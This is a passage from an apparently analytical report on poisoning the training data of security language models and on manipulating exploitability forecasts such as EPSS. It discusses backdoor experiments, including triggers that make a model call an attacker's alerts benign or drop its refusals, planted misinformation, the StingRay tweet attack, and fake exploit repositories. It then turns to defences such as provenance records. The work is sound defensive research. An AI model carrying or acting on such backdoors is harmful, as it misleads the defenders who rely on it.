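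The clean dataset contained 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each consisted of a user's name, a short description of a suspicious process, and a label. The poisoned dataset added 100 malicious alerts naming Alice as the user, all labelled benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to choose between the two labels, once on the clean dataset and once on the poisoned one. They measured accuracy on a general set of alerts and tested the models on separate malicious alerts from Alice. The last two rows of the table below are calculated for a program that always gives the same answer.

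| Model | General accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts called benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Always "benign" | about 85% | 100% |
| Always "malicious" | about 15% | 0% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result "a perfect, reliable backdoor". They point out that the poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as the untuned ones, so a team that compared models only on accuracy might well adopt a poisoned one.

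But a backdoor has to be selective, and the published figures don't show that these models were. Both poisoned models look very much like a program that answers "benign" to everything, which would miss everyone's malicious alerts, including Alice's.

The matching scores are also suspicious. The two models' accuracies were ten points apart after clean training but identical to a tenth of a point after poisoning. The poisoned models' 82.7% and untuned Qwen's 17.3% also add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, the untuned model classified every alert as malicious, and the poisoned models classified every alert as benign. The split that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe would leave 100 alerts for testing, but no single run on 100 alerts can give 82.7%. A test set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious, would fit every accuracy in the table.

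This evidence is circumstantial, and the label counts point the other way. The poisoned training data included roughly 135 malicious alerts with correct labels, along with about 90 of Alice's. Malicious-looking alerts were therefore labelled malicious about 60% of the time, so even a model that ignored names would have been more accurate if it kept flagging them. The data alone wouldn't explain the models calling everything benign, so if they did, something about the training must have contributed.

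Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users. If the models caught those alerts and missed only Alice's, the backdoor would be real. A stricter test would be to change only the name in each alert and check whether the model's answer changed. Training a model on 100 mislabelled alerts from many different users would also help. If that model did just as badly on Alice's alerts, her name would not be the cause.

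The Llama results are better evidence of harm than the Qwen ones. Clean Llama missed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts, and poisoned Llama missed all of them. Clean Qwen already missed 71%, and its general accuracy was about one point higher than the 85% it would get by always answering "benign", so it had little detection ability for the poison to destroy.

The imagined attack would probably also need to be selective to go unnoticed. The team in the scenario cares most about not missing real threats, so if its new model dismissed every alert, the team would probably notice when it next checked how many real attacks the model had caught. The experiment shows that accuracy is a bad way to choose a model when 85% of the test cases have the same answer. It remains unclear whether 100 mislabelled alerts can make a model miss threats involving one user without changing how it handles other alerts.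 Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the paper as an early investigation and acknowledge that real alerts are far more varied than theirs.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Experiments outside security have measured more carefully how much poison an attack needs. Souly and colleagues summarise the earlier work. In 2023 Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples during instruction tuning to make the T5 model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. An attacker would want a similar effect in an alert classifier, so that a chosen name makes an alert look benign. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data.

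If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of a corpus, the number of documents needed soon becomes impractical as the corpus grows. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. They wanted to know whether the attacker does need more documents for a larger corpus.

To find out, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally had more training data, as is normal practice. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random and designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger. They then measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's output with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, they counted the attack as successful.

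The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same across model sizes, even though the documents' share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia by resuming pretraining from the halfway point, which is closer to how Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B. 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.008% of the 5.1 billion tokens of security text used to train Foundation-Sec-8B.

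They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. At lower learning rates, which make each training step smaller, the attack needed more poisoned examples.

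These results suggest that the percentage of clean data is the wrong measure of safety against backdoors. A model trained on a corpus that is 99.99% clean could still have one. Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text. That argument is less convincing for an attacker who could already publish 250 web pages, because the work stays about the same unless the larger corpus includes sources that are easier to reach.

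Later tests also make it harder to generalise about model size. In 2026 Li and colleagues compared several kinds of attack under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with its size. Attacks that edit the weights directly worked less well on modern models than they had on earlier ones. A backdoor that carries over from one language to another had reportedly worked almost perfectly in larger models but failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These attacks differ from planting documents, so the results don't contradict the finding about 250 documents, but they do mean that developers shouldn't assume the same number applies to every backdoor and model.

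A backdoor must also survive later training. In the language-switching experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. When the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. The two million examples used to fine-tune Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning might therefore remove a backdoor planted in the crawled text. But a backdoor learned in pretraining may last longer than one learned in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that gibberish backdoors survived both instruction tuning and preference tuning, but didn't test this themselves and consider the evidence inconclusive.

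### False facts have to compete

Both pretraining attacks that Souly and colleagues tested used a trigger string that hardly ever appears in ordinary text. Every example containing the trigger therefore trained the model toward the same behavior, with no conflicting examples elsewhere in the corpus. A false claim about a well-known product is different because the corpus also contains true claims that conflict with it.

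As in the earlier example of ten articles about one flaw, the best-fitting probability for the false claim is its share of the texts. With *k* planted texts and *m* true ones in the same context, that is

$$p=\frac{k}{k+m}$$

The table applies this to 250 planted texts, with invented numbers of true ones.

| What the planted texts are about | True texts | Probability of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
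| A trigger that appears nowhere else | 0 | 100% |
| A flaw in obscure billing software | 5 | 98% |
| A flaw in a popular mail server | 500 | 33% |
| The same mail server, in a corpus 20 times larger | 10,000 | 2.4% |

The size of the corpus makes no difference for the trigger, which fits the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. For the mail server, the attacker would need 5,000 planted texts in the larger corpus to get back to 33%. The billing software is almost as easy a target as the trigger because few people have written about it. The products that an honest corpus covers worst may therefore also be the easiest to spread false information about.

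Real models follow such frequencies only roughly, and poisoned documents can fail even when nothing contradicts them, as 100 documents did in an attempt to plant a backdoor. One false blog post about the billing software might have no measurable effect on a model.

A false report also has fewer correct reports to compete with when a flaw has just been announced. Khurana and colleagues note that news of a flaw usually reaches social media and blogs before it reaches the NVD, and an attacker could post a false version early. By the time a developer collects a training corpus, perhaps months later, correct reports have usually accumulated. A system that retrieves the latest posts doesn't have that protection.

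The best evidence on planted falsehoods comes from medicine. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical articles to the Pile, a widely used training corpus. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that even a small amount of misinformation could produce harmful models. In the central result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

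TechSpot reports that at the same level of misinformation, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure means little without the error rate of an unpoisoned model. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't mentioned. This would be a drawback for an attacker who wants to hide a single activity, because errors in many places are easier to notice.

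The most popular open benchmarks couldn't detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. The same could easily happen in security, because a benchmark that asks for the weakness type behind a few thousand CVEs is unlikely to include a question about the one product that an attacker chose.

The medical team estimated that an attack on a Llama 2 model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100. This estimate keeps the share of false text at 0.001%, so the number of articles grows with the corpus. That is sensible if true statements grow along with the corpus, but it may greatly overestimate the number needed for a subject that few people write about. Combining the medical result with the 250-document result would instead suggest that a few hundred false articles could corrupt any model. Nobody seems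 to have varied the size of the corpus and the number of competing true statements separately, which would show which estimate is right.

Even if 40,000 is correct, the price is too low to stop a determined attacker. Getting thousands of false articles into a curated security corpus would be harder than writing them. The numbers are also hard to transfer from medicine to security, because a corpus contains a great deal of settled knowledge about vaccines, while many security claims are new and few people check them.

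### Documented cases

The closest real case concerns malware classification. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples in a short time to VirusTotal, a site where companies share suspicious files. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program to generate altered versions of one original file.

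Some of the altered files couldn't run, but security products still classified them as that ransomware. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of an entry from a MITRE collection of attacks on AI, goes further, stating that most of the files wouldn't run and that they poisoned the data vendors' models used to identify this family. Neither account says who did it or why. The person may have wanted to corrupt the classifiers, but could also have been testing which altered files the products would detect. Only the first would be deliberate poisoning as defined here. In either case, the affected systems were file classifiers, not language models trained on a threat corpus.

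Ranade and colleagues mention another case that resembles corpus poisoning. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that government-backed attackers had created fake accounts and blog posts about exploits to target security researchers. A crawler could have collected those posts, but the attackers were trying to deceive people rather than poison training data.

None of these works documents a real attack on the training corpus of a security language model. Khurana and colleagues described a threat, and the other teams made their own poison. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training. The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful one would be hard to detect. When Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the clean original on eight standard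 tests, no score differed by more than 0.01.

Attackers may also have easier options. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that instructions hidden in retrieved material are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. The same reasoning applies to a security team's model. A gang that poisons a corpus has to wait for a developer to crawl the text, train on it and release the model, and then for the hospital to install it, whereas a false advisory that the hospital's system retrieves can affect an answer the same day.

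## Exploitability forecasts built on unreliable evidence

The hospital's security team can't patch everything at once, so it needs to forecast which flaws attackers will use. Faulty records or a vague question can spoil that forecast. "Will attackers exploit the billing software?" has no clear answer until the team specifies the vulnerability, the period and the evidence that would count. A better question is whether sensors on a specified set of networks will record an attempt to use a particular CVE between 1 and 30 November.

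*EPSS Model*, a page by Empirical Security, the company that trains EPSS, defines the score as the probability of exploitation activity "being observed" over the next 30 days, so attacks that no sensor detects don't count.

CERT/CC (2022), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explained that version 2 of EPSS counted a vulnerability as exploited if an intrusion detection system raised an alert for an attempt to use it. These systems compare network traffic with signatures of known attacks. The alerts came from organisations that used AlienVault's or Fortinet's systems and shared their data. Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so the systems could not detect attacks on the other 90%. The author belonged to the EPSS working group but had no access to its data, and the data suppliers may have changed since 2022.

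### Severity, working code and attacks

People use "exploitable" and "exploited" to mean several different things. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a proof of concept, a functional exploit and an attack in the wild. A proof of concept triggers the flaw, often only by crashing the program. A functional exploit achieves the flaw's full effect, such as running the attacker's commands. An attack also requires someone who wants to use the exploit and a victim who hasn't patched the flaw.

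For vulnerabilities published between 1999 and early 2020, Suciu and colleagues found public PoCs for 21,849, evidence of functional exploits for 32,093 and evidence of attacks for 4,084. Functional exploits outnumber PoCs because the evidence for them includes commercial tools and ratings by security companies. A model trained to predict functional exploits would give probabilities about eight times as high, on average, as one trained to predict recorded attacks, and both could be accurate for the outcome they were trained to predict.

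Severity is a poor substitute for any of these. Suciu and colleagues tried every threshold on the CVSS version 3 rating of how easy a flaw is to exploit. At best, 19% of the flaws above the threshold had a functional exploit within a year. Microsoft's Exploitability Index, on which Microsoft rated Zerologon "Exploitation Less Likely", reached 45% at best on Microsoft's own products. Neither rating changes when new exploit code comes out.

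### How EPSS makes its estimate

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* recounts that the first version had 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. Version 2 switched to machine learning in 2022 and used more than 1,000. By late 2024 there were 1,477, according to Ikar (2024), in *Exploiting Trusted Systems*. They include:

- whether exploit code is public, and whether common attack tools scan for the flaw
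- how often people mentioned it on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days
- keywords in its description, such as "remote attacker"
- its CVSS answers, weakness type, vendor and age

A program called XGBoost combines these variables using many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It is trained on past exploitation activity, which Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, puts at around 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month. The system recalculates a probability of exploitation for each CVE every day. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes the scores, doesn't share the underlying data, model or code. Outsiders can therefore check the forecasts but can't trace an error to its source.

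EPSS also gives each CVE a percentile, which people can mistake for the probability. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.534% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, so 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited. The two numbers differ more further down the ranking, where a CVE in the middle has a very low probability because attackers exploit few flaws in any month.

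Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives 15 June 2026 as the release date for version 5, which scores more than 318,000 CVEs. On data from 4 May, version 5 reached 0.633 on the company's accuracy measure, compared with 0.514 for version 4. The announcement doesn't name the measure, but it lists a score of 0.025 for random guessing, which rules out the ordinary AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The measure is probably the area under a precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of positive cases. If so, about 2.5% of CVEs, or 8,000, counted as exploited in the test.

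That improvement applies to recorded attacks, and attacks on the hospital's systems may not be recorded. CERT/CC's author guessed that the sensors for version 2 were mostly in the offices of midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America. He advised against using that version to protect networks that control physical equipment, including those in healthcare. He also noted that it gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices.

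### Attacks that nobody records

In a hypothetical example, 500 flaws are in products that sensors monitor closely and 500 are in products that they hardly monitor. Attackers exploit 10% of the flaws in each group.

| | Closely watched | Hardly watched |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 500 | 500 |
| Flaws that attackers exploit | 50 | 50 |
| Share of those that sensors detect | 90% | 20% |
| Flaws recorded as exploited | 45 | 10 |
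| Recorded rate | 9% | 2% |

A model that fits these records as well as possible will forecast 9% for one group and 2% for the other, although the risk is the same for both. The difference comes entirely from wrong labels, unlike in the earlier example of popular and obscure products, where the labels were correct and attackers did prefer popular products. Collecting ten times as many records would give the same two rates.

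An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same sensors. The model would be perfectly calibrated against the records, meaning that 9% of the flaws it rated at 9% would be recorded as exploited. Its AUC would be 0.67 against the records but 0.5, no better than chance, against the true outcomes. A model that correctly gave every flaw a 10% chance would do worse on the test.

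This is feature-dependent label noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the kind of product. If sensors instead detected 55% of the exploited flaws in both groups, the recorded exploitation rate would be 5.5% for each. The forecasts would be too low but would still rank the two groups correctly. This second kind of noise is class-dependent, because only exploited flaws get wrong labels and each is equally likely to get one.

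A developer who knows the detection rates can correct for either kind. If attackers exploit a share *p* of a group and sensors detect a share *d* of those cases, the recorded rate is *dp*. A flaw labelled "unexploited" may be safe or may be a missed case, so the chance of that label is 1 − *dp*. The loss for such a flaw becomes

$$-\ln(1-dp)$$

instead of the usual −ln(1 − *p*), which punishes the model less for suspecting an attack. For the hardly watched group, *d* is 0.2, so a recorded rate of 2% leads the model to the true 10%.

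The correction needs a separate *d* for each group. If the developer knows only that sensors caught 55 of the 100 exploited flaws overall and uses 0.55 for both groups, the model's estimates are 16.4% and 3.6%, so one group still looks 4.5 times as risky as the other.

### Simulating the missing labels

Suciu and colleagues looked for this kind of noise in 12 sources of evidence about exploits. They tested eight features (six weakness types and the products Windows and Linux), and in every source at least four of them were statistically related to the presence of an exploit. They took this as a sign of bias in every source. But attackers may prefer some weaknesses, in which case even a source that recorded every attack would show such relationships. Their example of Symantec is more convincing, because the company had no product covering Linux and its data would therefore lack Linux exploits.

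To measure the damage, they trained a small neural network on vulnerabilities that had PoCs, write-ups and database entries. The network used word lists and features of the PoC code. In each run, they chose one feature, relabelled every vulnerability with that feature as unexploited, and then tested the network on the original labels. The table gives the precision, or the share of flagged vulnerabilities that had exploits, at the threshold that caught 80% of all exploited vulnerabilities. A network trained on the original labels had a precision of 0.83.

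| Relabelled group | Wrong labels in the group | Precision | Precision with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 93% | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 95% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Memory-buffer errors (CWE-119) | 44% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Linux | 32% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Relabelling cross-site scripting flaws, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, hurt precision most, followed by relabelling SQL injection flaws, in which an attacker's input becomes a database command. The share of wrong labels within each group of flaws explains this better than the total number of wrong labels. Relabelling cross-site scripting and relabelling memory-buffer errors each made about 14% of all the "unexploited" labels wrong, but only the first hurt precision badly. The share within the group was above 90% for cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and between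 32% and 44% for the other six features, where precision stayed at 0.78 or higher. When only some of a group's labels are wrong, the network can apparently still learn from other features which flaws in the group are dangerous.

Two existing corrections that apply a single noise rate to all "unexploited" flaws didn't restore precision for cross-site scripting and SQL injection. One left both unchanged, and the other raised precision for cross-site scripting to 0.67 but lowered it for SQL injection to 0.57. The researchers' own correction, which uses a separate noise rate for the affected group, recovered most of the lost precision but left cross-site scripting at 0.75.

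The correction method also needs information that a developer may not have, namely which feature is affected and correct labels for a few flaws with that feature. It therefore can't correct a problem that nobody has noticed. The samples had between 4 and 51 flaws, and some estimates of the share of wrong labels were poor. For Windows, the estimate was 87% and the actual share was 35%, although precision still recovered. The original labels were also incomplete, so the experiment shows how well the method repaired the added damage, not how accurate the forecasts were.

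Suciu and colleagues turned the noise correction off for their main evaluation. One month after disclosure, their system had a precision of 86% when it caught 60% of exploited flaws, while the next best classifier had 49%. The gain must therefore come from the system's better features.

The same arithmetic would apply to a language model fine-tuned on yes-or-no labels from these sources. Training on free text could introduce more errors, because "no known exploitation" can become "not exploited" when text is copied.

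### Proofs of concept that disagree

Two analysts can run PoCs for the same flaw and reach opposite conclusions. One may be running a version of the software that the flaw doesn't affect, or a defence that blocks the code. They may also disagree about whether a PoC worked if it crashes the program without giving the attacker control. Some PoCs work only because the author set up the test server in an unusual way. Others are fakes that do nothing, or malware meant to infect whoever runs them. A failed run shows only that this code failed on this system. Even if a run succeeds, it shows that exploitation is possible, not that any attacker has tried it.

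Many PoCs couldn't run as published. Of the 48,709 that Suciu and colleagues collected, 58% were text without code. A standard tool could parse only 37% of the Perl scripts until the researchers modified it and repaired malformed files. Their own tool could parse only 67% of the Python scripts, because web pages often destroy the indentation that Python relies on. These figures don't measure how many PoCs are fake, since a script may have worked for its author and broken when somebody copied it to a website.

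The existence of a PoC predicted functional exploits poorly, but its contents predicted them much better. Using only features of the code, the network identified half of the exploited flaws with a precision of 0.93. Part of this performance may come from a shortcut. Of the flaws with a PoC in Ruby, 92% had functional exploits, because many of those PoCs came from Metasploit, a toolkit of working exploits written in Ruby. Metasploit was also one of the sources of the labels, so for some flaws the code features partly revealed the label.

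A PoC can also cause the attack it seems to predict. Suciu and colleagues cite a report that code for CVE-2018-8440, a Windows flaw, led to real attacks within two days. That makes a working PoC better evidence than most press coverage, which tends to follow an attack. But a forecaster has to distinguish working PoCs from non-working ones, and an expert-sounding description doesn't prove that the code works.

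*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could generate proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) for 100 web vulnerabilities that people had reproduced. Given only a public description, the models produced valid PoCs for 8% of them. Of the failures that the study analysed, 86.4% came from missing context, such as where files were on the server. The models included GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models probably succeed more often. If people publish the failed attempts without testing them, a crawler will collect code that has the right CVE number and vocabulary but exploits nothing.

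### Asking a language model for a probability

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies from 2024 to 2026, and its index lists only four under exploitability. Researchers in the 23 studies either wrote a careful prompt for a general model, fine-tuned a model on vulnerability records, or had a program retrieve evidence and sometimes pass it through several models before answering.

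To get a number comparable with EPSS, a developer can ask whether sensors will record exploitation of a CVE within 30 days of a certain date and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

$$p=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

The developer can also ask the model to write a percentage, but the model generates it as text, so it may not match *p*. Neither number is a reliable probability until somebody has checked it against outcomes.

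The definition of exploitation is also harder to control in a language model than in EPSS, whose labels all follow one definition. The model's training texts use "exploited" to mean a demonstration, a functional exploit or an attack, and specifying one meaning in the prompt may not remove the influence of the others. Ullah and colleagues found a similar problem among researchers, who define labels and success so differently that two papers' scores may not measure the same thing.

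### Forecasts made with hindsight

A test of forecasting has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Otherwise the model may repeat a report that attackers exploited the flaw instead of predicting it. Ullah and colleagues warn that many evaluations can't rule this out. When researchers randomly split records from one period into training and test sets, the training set contains articles written after some of the test flaws became public. A language model may also have learned the outcome in pretraining. The review found that the advantage of language models over older methods varied between evaluation periods.

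In *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to measure how much hindsight improves exploitability forecasts. Their system uses a language model to turn documents into vectors rather than to generate text. It then finds documents close to each CVE and feeds features of those documents into a logistic regression. They set a decision date for each CVE, a fixed time after its publication, and discarded documents that were undated or dated after it. They then ranked the CVEs and counted how many of the top 50 were exploited after their decision dates.

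With a random split and no date filter, the top 50 contained 4.4% of the exploited flaws. With a split by time and the filter, it contained 0.5%. Alpay and Alpay describe this as an 8.5-fold inflation, but their test set had only 457 exploited flaws. If both runs used that set, 0.5% means one or two flaws, and one more in the top 50 would have cut the ratio by a half or a third. In their main experiment, where they also respected the dates, the figure was 2.6%. So the direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

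They also added a second model to pick out the documents most relevant to each CVE, and the share of exploited flaws in the top 50 fell from 2.6% to 1.6%. The documents it picked were mostly restatements of the CVE's description. A hospital system that retrieves the closest matches for a language model might likewise fill the prompt with copies of one advisory and miss a short post about an attack.

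Other researchers have also tested forecasts using only evidence available at the time. *ThreatLens* (2026), a system for ranking CVEs, uses weekly snapshots that contain only the evidence available by each cutoff. It trains on earlier weeks, tests on later ones, and never puts the same CVE in both sets. One of the four exploitability studies in the review, by Iannone and colleagues (2024), used only information available when a CVE was disclosed. Alpay and Alpay cite it as a warning that such forecasts are harder than retrospective scores suggest.

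Filtering documents by date is enough for a model trained only on those documents, but a pretrained language model may already contain information about later events. If a developer asks Foundation-Sec-8B about a flaw from 2023 and supplies only documents from that week, its answer may still draw on the attacks that followed, because its training data runs to April 2025. The test therefore needs flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff, as well as documents filtered by date. It also needs old copies of the database records, since NVD entries can change years after publication.

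Even a properly dated score can lag behind events. Suciu and colleagues tracked their system's score for CVE-2019-0604, a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint. Evidence of an exploit emerged 86 days after disclosure, when the score was still 0.03. The score rose to 0.22 after a technical write-up on day 87 and to 0.78 after another on day 352. CVE-2019-8394, a flaw in a help-desk product, had a single write-up at disclosure. Its score fell to 0.04 on day 10 and stayed there for the rest of the year. Evidence of an exploit emerged on day 412. CVE-2019-0708, a flaw in Windows Remote Desktop that eventually had 35 write-ups, scored high from the first day. These are three cases from a list of 15, but they are consistent with a system that depends on how much people write about a flaw.

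### Poisoning a Twitter-based predictor

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) poisoned an exploit predictor with an attack they call StingRay. The predictor was a linear classifier, not a language model, and used 72 features of each vulnerability, taken from CVSS, vulnerability databases and Twitter. Its training and test data covered 4,140 vulnerabilities. The 268 labeled positive were those with a public PoC, so the classifier predicted whether a PoC existed rather than whether an attack occurred.

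In the scenario, an attacker has developed an exploit and wants to keep the predictor from flagging the vulnerability it targets. The attacker can't add vulnerabilities to the training data or change their labels, but can post tweets. StingRay first looks for vulnerabilities in the training data that resemble the target, have no known exploit and have attracted few tweets. Fake accounts then tweet about those vulnerabilities using words typical of tweets about the target. When the predictor is next trained, it learns to associate those words with vulnerabilities labeled "unexploited".

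The researchers simulated 1,932 such attacks, each poisoning up to 20 vulnerabilities in the training data, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. Only 6% succeeded, which they attribute partly to the attacker's inability to change features from outside Twitter. If the training data contained few vulnerabilities similar to the target, the attack also needed more than 20 poisoned examples. The predictor's overall performance didn't change, so the successful attacks would have been hard to notice.

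StingRay did better against other systems.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Exploit predictor | 6% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 34% |
| Android malware detector | 50% |
| Image classifier | 70% |

These systems differ in many ways, but a comparison within the breach predictor supports the explanation. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only a few features and 63% of the time when the attacker could influence more. In the malware detector, limiting the attacker to about 40% of the features reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 32%.

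### Changing the inputs to EPSS

In December 2024, Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, changed the inputs to EPSS without altering its training. He chose an old vulnerability, CVE-2017-1235, which had few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. He had ChatGPT write tweets about it and created a GitHub repository with "exploit" in its name that contained only an empty Python file. The vulnerability's EPSS score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its percentile rose from the 41st to the 51st.

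The experiment was a single trial by a vendor that sells a competing way to manage such risks. Ikar made both changes at once, so it is unclear whether the tweets or the empty file raised the score. He had no comparison vulnerability, though he points out that the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. That makes coincidence less likely but doesn't exclude it.

The published scores are also probably percentages rather than fractions. If a CVE at the 51st percentile had a 14% chance of exploitation, almost half of all CVEs would have at least that chance, and the average would be at least about 7%. The random baseline for version 5 suggests an average nearer 2.5%. If the scores are percentages, the trial raised the forecast from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. Few teams would patch something sooner because of that increase, even though it moved the CVE up ten percentile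 points.

Empirical Security says version 5's classifier is better at finding exploit code that signals a higher risk. The classifier might recognise an empty file, but the company's announcement reports no test against deliberate fakes.

Ikar raised a score, whereas the gang planning to attack the hospital would want to lower one. The gang can add tweets but can't delete other people's. It could try to push its chosen flaw down the list by raising many other flaws' scores, but the small effect in this trial suggests that would take a lot of work. Alpay and Alpay warn that fake discussions or PoCs could move a score in either direction in a system like theirs, and that a date filter doesn't check whether evidence is genuine.

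An input attack could become poisoning if the developers later retrained the model on the altered data. Many fake repositories for flaws that nobody attacks would teach the model to give public exploit code too little weight, so real exploit code would raise scores less. This is an inference from how such models learn, and Ikar didn't test it.

### Whether text-only models lose the protection

StingRay mostly failed because the predictor used features that the attacker couldn't change. A language model that forecasts from text alone may have no such features. An attacker who writes an article can include a CVSS score, a list of affected versions and a statement that nobody has exploited the flaw. In the 2018 predictor, the CVSS score came from a separate source, and no tweet could change it. A text-only model has to learn from context which stated score is correct. If the developer trains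 on crawled reports, the attacker can also add new training examples, which StingRay's attacker couldn't do. Text-only models are therefore probably easier to poison, but none of these works tested this.

The image classifier result is another reason to doubt how much the protection would help. The classifier was a neural network, as language models are, and StingRay still succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker could change only a quarter of each image. Features the attacker could not change protected the linear models, but they may do less for a network that can learn to recognise one particular case. But images are very different from threat reports, so this is weak evidence.

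A developer can keep part of the protection by taking the labels from CISA's catalogue, which an attacker can't edit by publishing articles, and putting fields from the NVD into every prompt. Leaving out the sources that are easiest to fake may also help. In the 2021 experiments, Suciu and colleagues found that adding Twitter data didn't improve forecasts of functional exploits, because tweets mostly repeated the write-ups they linked to. Their earlier work, however, had found tweets useful for predicting attacks in the wild.

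A direct test would repeat the StingRay attack on a language model fine-tuned to forecast exploitation. One version of the model would receive only articles and posts, and another would also receive database fields that the attacker can't change. If the attack succeeded much more often on the first version, the fields would be protecting the second. The test would have to include obscure products as well as famous ones, because planted text about an obscure product has less genuine text to counter it.

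## Detecting and reducing the damage

Most repairs to a corpus depend on knowing where each passage came from. For example, database fields that an attacker can't change can protect a forecast only if the developer can still tell them apart from crawled text when training starts.

### Provenance and dates

A provenance record lists a passage's publisher, web address and publication date, and the date the crawler copied it. If a blog turns out to be a front for a criminal gang, the developer can find and delete everything that came from it. The record can also hold a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Hashes are especially useful for shared datasets that consist only of web addresses. An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace a page after the dataset's curator has approved it, but a developer who compares the downloaded page's hash with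 the recorded one will notice the change.

A digital signature ties the hash to the publisher's secret key. It shows that someone with the key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the text is true. A signed copy of Microsoft's Zerologon advisory would still have rated exploitation "less likely". Anyone who steals the key can also sign false text.

Governments recommend these measures for AI data in general. The main guide is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published on 22 May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). It sets out ten steps and covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (ADMIN Magazine, *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*). Its recommendations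 include signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure (CDO Magazine, *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems*, 2025). These make tampering harder but don't catch honest mistakes.

With provenance records, a program can write the source and date beside each claim in the training text to address outdated advisories and conflicts between sources. The experiments on dated facts and source markers suggest that models can use such tags, although those experiments used general knowledge and invented facts rather than threat data. The program should take the tag from the provenance record rather than the text itself, because an attacker can type "Source: NVD" at the top of a blog post. It also needs the original publication date, not the date of a repost.

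### Copies, aliases and suspect labels

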